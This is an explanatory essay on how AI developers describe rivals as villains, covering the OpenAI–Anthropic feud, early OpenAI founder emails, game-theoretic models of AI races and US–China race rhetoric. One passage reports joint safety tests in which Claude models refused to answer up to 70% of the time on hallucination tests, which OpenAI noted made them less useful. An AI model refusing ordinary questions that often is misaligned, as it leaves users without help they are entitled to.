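# Villain framing of rival AI developers and its effect on safety cooperation

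## What villain framing is and which kinds of cooperation it could harm

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Several of their leaders also warn that AI could do great harm if someone builds it carelessly, which gives the companies reasons to cooperate on safety but also gives each a reason to describe the others as the danger. Villain framing means attributing a rival's actions to bad character or motives, such as recklessness, dishonesty or malice. People disagree about whether this framing makes safety cooperation harder or merely accompanies a rivalry that would make it hard anyway.

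A February 2026 memo to staff from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shows the difference between villain framing and plainer criticism. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI had announced a Pentagon deal the same day. *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, in The Decoder, reports that Amodei objected to the contract because it let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". He argued that technical safeguards could not make up for this, since a model cannot tell whether the data it analyses comes from Americans or foreigners. This is conduct criticism, a specific, checkable complaint about what a rival did that leaves its motives open. Amodei used villain framing in the same memo when he called OpenAI's messaging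 "mendacious" and "an example of who they really are", as Goldman (2026) reported in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*.

A lawyer or an engineer can check the complaint about the contract, and OpenAI could answer it by changing the contract. It did so the following Monday, after its own employees and the public had objected to the deal. New clauses barred deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought data. Lawyers then pointed out that a word like "deliberate" leaves room for incidental surveillance, and objections of this kind can lead to further improvements in the text. OpenAI can't answer the charge that the contract shows "who they really are" by revising it, because that charge treats one contract as evidence about everything else the company has done or will do. Someone who accepts the charge may see a better contract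 only as an attempt to hide OpenAI's real character.

Villain framing can be accurate, because some people do act in bad faith, and a long enough series of checkable complaints can support a conclusion about character. Amodei had worked with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than four years, and he presented the Pentagon deal as part of a pattern he had often seen. Criticism limited to conduct can still be wrong or petty.

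### Four claims that run together

To call a rival capable, careless, subject to bad incentives or evil is to make four different claims, with different consequences for cooperation.

A capable rival is worth having an agreement with, because a pact that leaves out the strongest competitor restrains very little. Calling a rival careless is criticism of its conduct as long as the speaker names a practice, such as a skipped test or a weak safeguard. If anything, such carelessness is a reason to share safety information, because the careless developer needs it most. The charge becomes villain framing when the speaker treats carelessness as a character trait and means that the rival does not care whom it hurts.

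To say that a rival has bad incentives is to describe its situation, and usually the speaker's situation too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, described a race to the bottom in which companies that would each prefer safer systems cut their spending on safety because they expect the others to. The remedies, such as liability law and regulation, are impersonal. To keep the analysis pessimistic, they treated companies as if profit were their only motive, but they warned that they did not find this plausible and that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. So saying that a rival has bad incentives may do some damage, even though it is the least personal of the unflattering claims.

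To someone who thinks a rival is evil, its promises are worthless, its requests for information are a kind of spying, and stopping it from winning justifies almost any speed of development. Few people argue for that position step by step. Listeners more often reach it from one of the milder claims. Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies knowingly selling a harmful product, according to a Wall Street Journal account that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried. The comparison is partly about incentives and partly an accusation. A listener can take away the point that tobacco firms profited from a harmful product, or the charge that they knew it was harmful.

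### What each kind of cooperation asks of the parties

Safety cooperation here means sharing safety information, agreeing on joint standards, and showing restraint in the AI race. None of these requires companies to stop competing. Askell and colleagues count a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, however hard it competes on research and products.

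Sharing information exposes secrets and weaknesses. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, after both had relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training) less well than two of OpenAI's own, and that they refused to answer up to 70% of the time on tests for invented facts. OpenAI noted that the refusals avoided errors but made the models less useful, and it made no claims about Anthropic's character. About six months later Elon Musk, whose company xAI also competes with Anthropic, did make such a claim, in a post that Fox Business reported under the title *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*. The joint tests exposed fairly little, since the models were already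 public and OpenAI reached Claude through an interface open to any customer. Warning a rival about a flaw in an unreleased model, or about a security breach, would expose much more.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI risk scenarios sorted by game-theoretic structure, classes setting joint standards as a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from settling on the same rule but may prefer different ones. A developer with a strong security team will favour strict security rules, and its rivals will notice. Villain framing could do harm here by drawing attention to who proposed a clause and away from what the clause would do. Once the parties settle on a rule that is easy to follow, they have little reason to break it, but a developer can gain time on its rivals by quietly ignoring a burdensome one.

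Race restraint means deliberately developing or releasing AI more slowly than one could, usually on condition that rivals do the same. It is the most demanding kind of cooperation, because a developer gives up revenue and position now in return for restraint by rivals that it cannot fully observe and that has to last for months or years. Verification, meaning ways of checking that another party keeps an agreement without having to trust it, can make up for some of the missing confidence, but it carries risks too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, borrows from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who studied why arms control treaties are rare, the idea that inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected side.

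### Three ways to describe a race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Suppose two developers would both gain if both spent an extra month on testing. Both still release early, because doing so wins customers if the rival tests and avoids losing them if the rival releases early too. In a single encounter, a developer's opinion of its rival doesn't change this choice. That opinion starts to matter when the encounter repeats without a known end, because each side then has to guess whether the other will respond to its restraint by holding back later.

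In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other will also restrain itself, so the outcome depends on what each believes about the other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses Rousseau's stag hunt to explain this. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they eat stag, which they all like best. If one runs after a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the others get nothing. Nobody wants to cheat, but a hunter may still fear that his neighbour has misunderstood the plan, will lose his head at the sight of a rabbit, or doubts some third man. Jervis adds a point that bears directly on villain framing, which is that a hunter who voices such suspicions makes the others more afraid that he himself will run. They then become more likely to run, and this makes running the sensible choice for him. This can happen even if nobody believes the accusation, as long as the others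 take it as a sign that the accuser is about to run.

A security dilemma arises when steps one side takes to protect itself frighten the other into responding. It can make either of the other two situations worse. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German trade and colonies. An AI developer that hurries to take the lead because it believes it is the most careful is in a similar position. Its rivals can see it hurrying but have only its word that it is careful. Villain framing attributes a rival's speed to malice when fear might be enough to explain it.

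Researchers disagree about which game describes AI development. *GT-HarmBench* treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma, because the risks of war, loss of control and domestic tyranny would be so great that each government would prefer that nobody raced. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the answer depends on how great the danger is. Its model has two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at its own fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed that knowledge, both firms face a chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, pacing is a stable outcome and racing at full speed is not. In between,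 both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Villain framing could have the most effect in that middle range. Two firms that think the danger is slight will race however much they respect each other, so there is no restraint for villain framing to destroy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar feature in its design. In any single round, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, and joint safety is better only if the accumulated chance of losing everything is large enough. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit and have no opinion of each other's character, so the model cannot show what happens when one firm thinks the other's victory would be a catastrophe in itself.

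Villain framing weakens two of the conditions that Jervis says make cooperation more likely in such situations. It lowers each side's expectation that the other will cooperate, and it makes holding back alone look worse, since the side that holds back would now be losing to a villain. Formal models of AI races call this second quantity enmity and give it a number. A fixed image of the rival may even keep a side from considering restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covers what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and it recommends building, but it omits the case in which neither built. A settled belief that Russia would build could explain the omission, though so could ordinary military habit.

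### Separating the effect of words from the effect of rivalry

Goldman asked how much safety cooperation anyone could expect from OpenAI and Anthropic when their leaders plainly could not get along and competition was so fierce. Her question combines two causes, personal hostility and competition, that are difficult to separate. Separating them means asking whether the same companies, in the same market and with the same record of conduct, would cooperate more on safety if their leaders described one another differently.

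Rivalry may be a confounder, a common cause of both the insults and the lack of cooperation. Anthropic has an internal brand strategy, according to the Journal's account in To Vima, that casts the company as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors, and both it and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Such competition gives companies a commercial reason both to insult their rivals and to avoid concessions, so insults and non-cooperation would rise and fall together even if words had no effect. Competition can also explain weaker safety without any insults. Anthropic revised its main safety policy so that it would no longer hold back alone from developing a model it did not yet know how to make safe, and Goldman attributed this to competitive pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* points to the same cause in its title. Trust is only one of the five conditions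 for cooperation that Askell and colleagues name; the other four concern what each side stands to gain or lose.

Real misconduct may also cause both the villain framing and the distrust. The Journal describes Amodei agreeing to stay at OpenAI in 2018 on condition that two colleagues would not be in charge, then learning that Altman had told the same two they could fire him, which Amodei felt conflicted with the promise. If he judged that rightly, his distrust came from experience, and his later language expressed it rather than created it. Sometimes a loss of cooperation comes before the insult, as when Musk criticised Anthropic earlier in 2026 after reports that it had cut off xAI's access to Claude models.

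AI developers' public words about rivals do not always match their private dealings with them. Musk called Anthropic "evil" in February 2026 and three months later agreed to rent it data centre capacity (Roytburg, 2026). In the week Amodei's memo leaked, an OpenAI policy executive said her company was working to get the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label removed from Anthropic. Amodei soon apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views (Fortune, 2026). These cases show that harsh language is an unreliable guide to what companies will do. They show less about safety cooperation, because courts can enforce a rental contract whatever the parties think of each other.

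The explanations predict different things. If rivalry is the cause, cooperation should weaken as the race tightens and recover as it loosens, whatever developers say about each other. If misconduct is the cause, people who know the facts but have never heard the insults should be just as unwilling to cooperate, and they should become more willing if the rival's conduct improves. If villain framing has a separate effect, describing a rival differently should change how people treat it even when its conduct and the stakes stay the same. That effect should be easiest to see in people who have had no dealings with the rival. Amodei's memo went to more than 2,000 employees, many of whom can never have worked with Altman. A survey of their willingness to run another joint test with OpenAI, taken the week before the memo and the week after, would be better evidence than quotations from the two chief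 executives.

Experiments come closest to that kind of comparison, because a researcher can assign the description at random. But the participants are usually strangers playing for small stakes for about an hour, and they don't have to deal with each other afterwards. Historical cases, above all in arms control, involve real enemies and real stakes, but there are few of them, and in each one the rhetoric changed along with leaders, budgets and weapons. The record of the AI companies is the most direct evidence but also the most limited. It covers about a decade, much of it comes from leaks and the companies' own announcements, and companies don't announce joint tests they decided not to run.

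## How AI companies came to portray one another as dangerous

Some of the best evidence of how AI developers privately see their rivals comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued the company and Altman in 2024. Many of the founders' early emails became public through the case, and OpenAI published more in its own defence. Each side had reasons to release what helped it, so the collection is not a fair sample. But the founders wrote the emails years before the lawsuit, which makes them better evidence of motive than most of what the founders have said since.

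### A company founded so that Google would not be first

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

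Altman did not accuse Google of anything in that email, or say why he wanted someone else to win. The accusation came from Musk, who feared DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought, and its head, Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The only things he mentioned DeepMind doing were making progress and hiring good people. This was an early, private example of villain framing, and Musk used it in a discussion of how much OpenAI should pay its recruits.

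In November 2015, while drafting OpenAI's public announcement, Brockman wrote that he wanted it to enter the field "as a neutral group" that would collaborate widely and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. He also thought neutrality would appeal to the researchers he wanted to hire. Musk liked the draft but wanted to announce $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million, so that the project would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook.

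On 11 December, the day OpenAI launched, its founders were talking privately about a war. Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired. He said the recruits felt great and were joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk told the new staff that far richer organisations outgunned them, "but we have right on our side". Yet on Altman's account, DeepMind was trying to outbid a competitor for scientists.

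### The same fear turned on Musk

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that OpenAI needed much more money for computing, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half of the shares, according to Brockman's messages at the time, and he wanted control at the start. On 20 September Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent Musk and Altman a letter from himself and Brockman. They reminded Musk of his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and said they shared it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

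Sutskever and Brockman drew their evidence from the negotiation. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. A week earlier, he had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew, until he had about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. They still expected him to keep control once the company came close to AGI, whatever he intended at the time.

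Sutskever and Brockman came closer to criticizing conduct than Musk had in his criticism of DeepMind, since they objected to a deal term that Musk could change. They also asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motive, and they listed their own failings.

Musk answered the letter nine minutes later, saying that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the two letter writers made a firm commitment to stay. Altman told a colleague of Musk's that he had lost a lot of trust in them. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and then backed a proposal to attach it to Tesla, his car company. He left the board that February and later started xAI.

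Musk had backed OpenAI partly to keep any one person from controlling AI, but within three years he sought control of the company himself. Fear of Hassabis may never have been his main reason for backing it, or he may have sincerely believed that control was dangerous in anyone's hands but his own.

### The split that produced Anthropic

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led much of the work on its early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. His break with its leaders began with a plan for cooperation. According to the Wall Street Journal account in To Vima, a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed in the autumn of 2017 that OpenAI help to coordinate the AI companies and eventually bring them and the US government into an international agreement. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money. He suggested that OpenAI sell AGI to governments, specifically the nuclear powers on the United Nations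 Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China came close to treason, and he considered resigning.

Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people for a book on the AI companies, told the story at greater length in The Atlantic in September 2026. The details reached Chinese readers through two summaries, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026). According to 龙, Amodei wrote to OpenAI's executives in December 2017 that the plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration and had never considered selling AGI to any country. In 量子位's version, the plan began as a consortium of countries sharing the benefits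 and risks, and only later became a competition for early access. If that is right, each side is describing a real stage of the plan, chosen to suit its view of the other.

Over the next two years Amodei began recording occasions on which he thought Altman had misled him. One concerned the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another project, and help it, if that project came closer to a safe AGI. When Microsoft was negotiating a $1 billion investment, Amodei wanted the contract to guarantee that Microsoft could not block OpenAI from merging with such a project. 龙 reports that Altman told him Microsoft would not agree, and that Amodei came to believe Altman had given way to get the deal done, or had never raised the point, and had then lied about it. Altman says he does not remember the dispute, according to 量子位.

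In November 2019 Altman tried to make peace with Amodei by promoting him to vice president of research and promising him as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever received. By Altman's account, in an email to the board quoted by To Vima, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". A few months later, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, also a senior manager at OpenAI, of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad reports about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, but when Daniela called that executive into the room, the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began to shout.

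People at OpenAI remember the same years differently. Former colleagues told Roose that Amodei often announced that OpenAI must do something because it was morally right, a shortcut to winning any argument that annoyed staff outside the safety group. 量子位 recounts that managers suspected him of using safety to gain power over decisions, while he suspected them of being ready to drop any safety measure that got in the way of business. Amodei also quarrelled with colleagues over credit and territory. He was angry in 2018 to find that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without him, and he fought to keep Brockman off the language model project. The Decoder, summarising the Journal's reporting, describes a conflict between caution and growth that personal grievances and concerns about status made worse. These explanations are compatible, because a person who thinks his colleagues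 will misuse power has a principled reason to want it for himself, and outsiders can't easily tell that motive from others.

In 2019 Amodei considered leaving OpenAI for DeepMind, the laboratory OpenAI's founders had set out to beat. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked with him, suggested leaving with everyone who cared about safety and starting something new. In 2020 Amodei gave OpenAI his conditions for staying, which included letting the safety team block product releases. According to 龙, he expected a refusal but hoped the demand would push Altman into a compromise. By the time OpenAI refused, Amodei and six others had already set up a private chat channel called "BATNA", a negotiators' abbreviation for the best alternative to an agreement.

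They called the exit talks "the Divorce". Those leaving had a few weeks to recruit OpenAI staff, then could not approach anyone there for a year. They could also take some internal research documents. The two Chinese accounts differ on what the parties agreed about criticizing each other. 龙 writes that both sides signed an agreement never to disparage each other in public, while 量子位 mentions only that they discussed whether they could speak ill of each other. A signed agreement would help explain why the two companies seldom attacked each other by name for the next five years. The one-year recruiting ban shows that the two sides could still agree on specific, time-limited terms despite the split.

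Amodei's parting memo was measured. It contrasted "market" companies such as OpenAI, which hoped to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which would do safety research and deal with the wider dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal was three parts public good to one part market. In 2021 he planned a laboratory of about 50 people. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. Amodei still explains his departure in terms of trust. He told Bloomberg in June 2026 that there was no point arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust, and that it was better for each side to "go off and do your thing" (Business Today, 2026).

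### What they said in public and in private in 2026

For years the companies' public remarks about each other were indirect. In May 2025 Anthropic put up billboards in San Francisco that advertised "The one without all the drama", which many people took as a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. The tone changed with the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, describes a set of Anthropic advertisements titled "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation". They mocked advertising inside chatbots, which OpenAI was planning, and ended by promising that Claude would stay free of it.

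The advertisements' titles are moral accusations, but the complaint is about a business decision that anyone can check. Before the game, Altman replied on X that the advertisements were "funny" but "clearly dishonest", and wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people" while OpenAI wanted to reach billions who could not pay. Daniela Amodei, by then Anthropic's president, said on television that the campaign was about Anthropic, not OpenAI or any other company, though probably few viewers believed her. Brockman shared a colleague's post that contrasted OpenAI's positive outlook with Anthropic's negative one, and called it a fundamental difference between the companies.

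Later that month, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi had the technology leaders on stage join hands and raise them. Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, touched elbows instead. The picture spread widely as a symbol of the feud, but it is weak evidence. Amodei later called the summit "extremely disorganised", so awkwardness may partly explain the gesture.

The harsher language comes from material that its writers did not publish. Amodei wrote his memo about OpenAI's Pentagon deal on Friday 27 February, and the press had it by 4 March. Goldman reported that, besides the charge of mendacity, Amodei described many of Altman's comments as "straight up lies" and "gaslighting". He also wrote that Anthropic had lost favour with the Pentagon because it had not given the Trump administration the "dictator-style praise" that he said Altman was willing to give, according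 to DT Next's *For OpenAI's Altman, Anthropic's Amodei competition getting deeply personal*.

*In Anthropic Feuds, the Personal Collides With the Political*, by Wingfield, Woo and colleagues, reports that the memo derailed Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. So harsh words can damage a negotiation. But the Pentagon belonged to the government that Amodei had insulted, and the defence secretary had already said that he was declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk. The episode is weak evidence of how the memo affected relations with OpenAI.

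Other remarks are known only because unnamed people described them to reporters. The Journal reported in March that Amodei had compared the court battle between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and had called Brockman's $25 million donation to a political group supporting Trump "evil". The comparison of rivals to tobacco companies comes from the same reporting. 龙, citing Roose's article, adds that Amodei had called Altman and OpenAI "evil" in internal messages some years earlier, and that a communications executive asked him to delete the words during the boardroom crisis of 2023 in case they leaked. In private, OpenAI employees described the Amodeis as power-hungry virtue signallers who warned about AI while speeding it up.

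Amodei's strongest language was private, and Anthropic's own publicists wanted it gone. This suggests that he meant it, since a company using villain framing only as marketing would save its strongest language for customers. But striking messages are more likely to be leaked and reported, so the known ones may be harsher than most private messages. Amodei also had an audience to persuade, because the message went to thousands of employees.

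Amodei does not talk this way about every competitor. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI* reports that Altman complained on a podcast in April about how "certain other labs" spoke of OpenAI, and that Amodei rejected the idea that no one in AI trusts anyone. Amodei gave the example of Hassabis, whom he had known for 15 years and worked with on a number of issues. Google competes with Anthropic too, so competition alone cannot explain why he distrusts one rival and trusts the other. Personal experience explains it better. His trust in Hassabis is also surprising because OpenAI's founders had worried that Hassabis might create a dictatorship.

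### What the framing does for the people who use it

OpenAI first used its moral claims to recruit. Musk told Altman in December 2015 that the whole point of OpenAI's founding announcement was to attract top talent, and in January 2018 Brockman wrote to him that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". OpenAI could not match what the largest companies paid, and a good cause made up only some of the difference. The day after the launch, OpenAI also raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each and asked them to promise to ignore counteroffers. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being, but that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as AGI came closer.

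Customers are another audience for this framing. Few people choosing a chatbot can judge how carefully its maker tests it, and a contrast with a suspect rival is much easier to grasp than a safety report. Anthropic draws that contrast in its billboards and advertisements, and OpenAI's Altman drew it in his line about rich people. According to DT Next, Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store in 16 countries around the time of the Pentagon dispute, with more than a million downloads a day. Anthropic's public refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a likelier cause than anything it said about OpenAI.

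Villain framing also gives people who believe AI could be catastrophic a reason to start another company that builds it. The argument is that no one can stop AI, and that the wrong people will build it first unless better people do. Altman's first email to Musk already contained most of this argument, which depends on both premises. If people could stop AI, a dangerous Google would be a reason to stop Google, and if Google were trustworthy, anyone who thought AI was inevitable could go and work there instead of starting a rival.

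VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, finds the same reasoning in Amodei. Drawing on Roose's book and interviews, he describes Amodei as likening himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and decided that America had to build or control the bomb or lose to Nazi Germany. VandeHei reads Amodei as having to get there "before the reckless do", and adds that it is unclear whether the reckless are China or Altman. This is one journalist's reading of another journalist's book, and it simplifies Szilard, who first urged his colleagues to keep the discovery secret and, after helping to start the bomb project, fought to restrain the bomb's use.

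Anyone can use the argument, including against the last person who used it. OpenAI's founders used it against Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI on similar grounds, and some people at OpenAI now regard Anthropic as the hypocrite in the race. Every company founded this way adds another party that would have to agree to any pact on restraint.

The argument may still be a good one. If the leading developer is careless, a more careful second developer could be worth having even if it speeds up AI development somewhat, because it can show that safer practices are affordable and can hire people who would otherwise have no say. Amodei's group had asked for the power to block unsafe releases but did not get it. Whether Anthropic has helped depends on how much it has changed its rivals' safety practices and how much it has sped up their work. Daniela Amodei has wondered aloud whether the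 company might accidentally be making things worse, according to 龙.

### Whether distrust caused the race

The release of ChatGPT is the best-documented case of one AI company hurrying another. In late 2022, according to four people who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) concludes that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry.

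This is good evidence that rivalry sped things up, but much weaker evidence about villain framing. Reuters' sources do not describe Altman as thinking that Anthropic was reckless or wicked, or that the world would be in danger if its chatbot came out first. His reaction fits a prisoner's dilemma, and a chief executive might react the same way to any competitor about to launch a similar product, including one he admired.

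Distrust did play a part earlier, because Anthropic existed as a competitor only after seven people had decided that they could not trust OpenAI's leaders. If they had stayed, or if Amodei had gone to DeepMind, OpenAI would have had one fewer competitor in 2022 and perhaps a stronger safety faction. But it would still have faced large companies that were already spending heavily to be first in AI, for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's opinion of them. According to the 2016 emails, Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, and Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google's main AI research group had around 100,000 of the specialised chips needed for AI training.

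More recent contests look just as commercial. On 5 February 2026, three days before the Super Bowl, OpenAI released a new coding model less than an hour after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 (Tech Brew, 2026). In June, Anthropic announced a confidential filing for a share sale and OpenAI followed a week later, each hoping to influence how investors would value the other. Reuters compares the feud to those between Musk and Jeff Bezos over rockets and between Bill Gates and Steve Jobs over software. The rivalry between Gates and Jobs did not depend on either man thinking the other might end the world. "It's all-out war between these guys," the head of a company that ranks AI models told Reuters, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*.

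Google's leaders have not had a feud of this kind with Amodei. Yet Goldman notes that both Google and OpenAI have declared an internal "code red", an order to respond urgently to competitors' products. Fear of a rival can evidently make a company hurry even when it does not hate that rival. Distrust explains a good deal about who entered the AI race and why they would not work together, but much less about how fast they developed AI after that.

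## How American and Chinese developers are portrayed as adversaries

American warnings about Chinese AI are usually about a country, whereas the distrust between OpenAI and Anthropic is mainly about a few people and grew out of years in which their leaders worked together. In its comments on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The term "CCP-built" covers Alibaba, which is also an online retailer, the much smaller DeepSeek, and any future Chinese AI developer.

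Governments can also base laws on how a country is described. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A Chinese developer with excellent safety practices faces the same restrictions as a careless one. OpenAI could respond to criticism of its Pentagon contract by changing the contract, but DeepSeek can't exempt itself from the restrictions by testing its models better. The restrictions may still be wise, since a government can put pressure on any company within its borders. But they remove one reward a foreign developer might otherwise get for behaving well.

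### Talk of a race and an actual race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the dangers of describing AI development as a race as well as those of an actual race, including a temptation to cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because people act on what they think their rival is doing. An American official who believes China is racing will see a safety rule as helping China. If the United States then drops the rule and speeds up, Chinese officials have a reason to speed up too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw some basis for talk of a race, since research groups were already competing for a small pool of talented people and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration.

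Ó hÉigeartaigh and three others later traced how American companies had promoted in Washington the idea of an AI race with China, and Transformer published an account of their findings in 2026. In one of the earliest cases, Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", two years after he had proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk. He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match the Chinese project. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

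Other companies used competition with China as an argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests before powerful models were released. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funded a group that ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people can get anything done by attaching "the word China" to it.

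Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for tighter export controls on chips so that China could not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position fits the company's business interests, though Amodei's also fits what he has long said about the dangers of AI.

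This is good evidence that companies found the argument useful, but much weaker evidence that it changed policy. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China and won large Pentagon contracts, but they might have won them anyway. Transformer acknowledges that some people making the argument sincerely believe it. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for two of the research groups that the publication describes as shaping Biden's approach to China. Because Transformer criticises its own funder's projects, it deserves a little more trust than if it criticised only its opponents.

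Transformer is less persuasive when it argues that China is not really racing towards AGI. The Chinese government's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips partly because the United States restricts their sale, so low spending on computing may be due more to limited supply than to a lack of demand.

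Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the Trump administration released its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant pointed out that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In Washington, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials" after he appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation. In both countries, talk of a race seems to have made advocates of cooperation look naive or disloyal.

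Anecdotes like these cannot show how large the effect is, but a survey experiment could measure part of it. One randomly chosen group would read that China is racing to dominate AI, and another would read the same facts about Chinese models with no mention of a race or of China's motives. Both groups would then say whether they supported mandatory safety tests or a shared hotline for AI accidents. Comparing their answers would separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the rivalry itself. Most respondents would never negotiate a safety agreement, however, so the result might not hold for the people who do.

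### The case for treating China as an adversary

The best argument for the adversarial view is that very capable AI might make China's one-party government impossible to remove, and this argument does not depend on China racing towards AGI. The state censors its citizens and watches them closely. Surveillance on that scale needs many people to read and listen, and some of them may refuse or leak. AI could do much of their work cheaply and would be less likely to refuse. The government could also sell the same tools to others.

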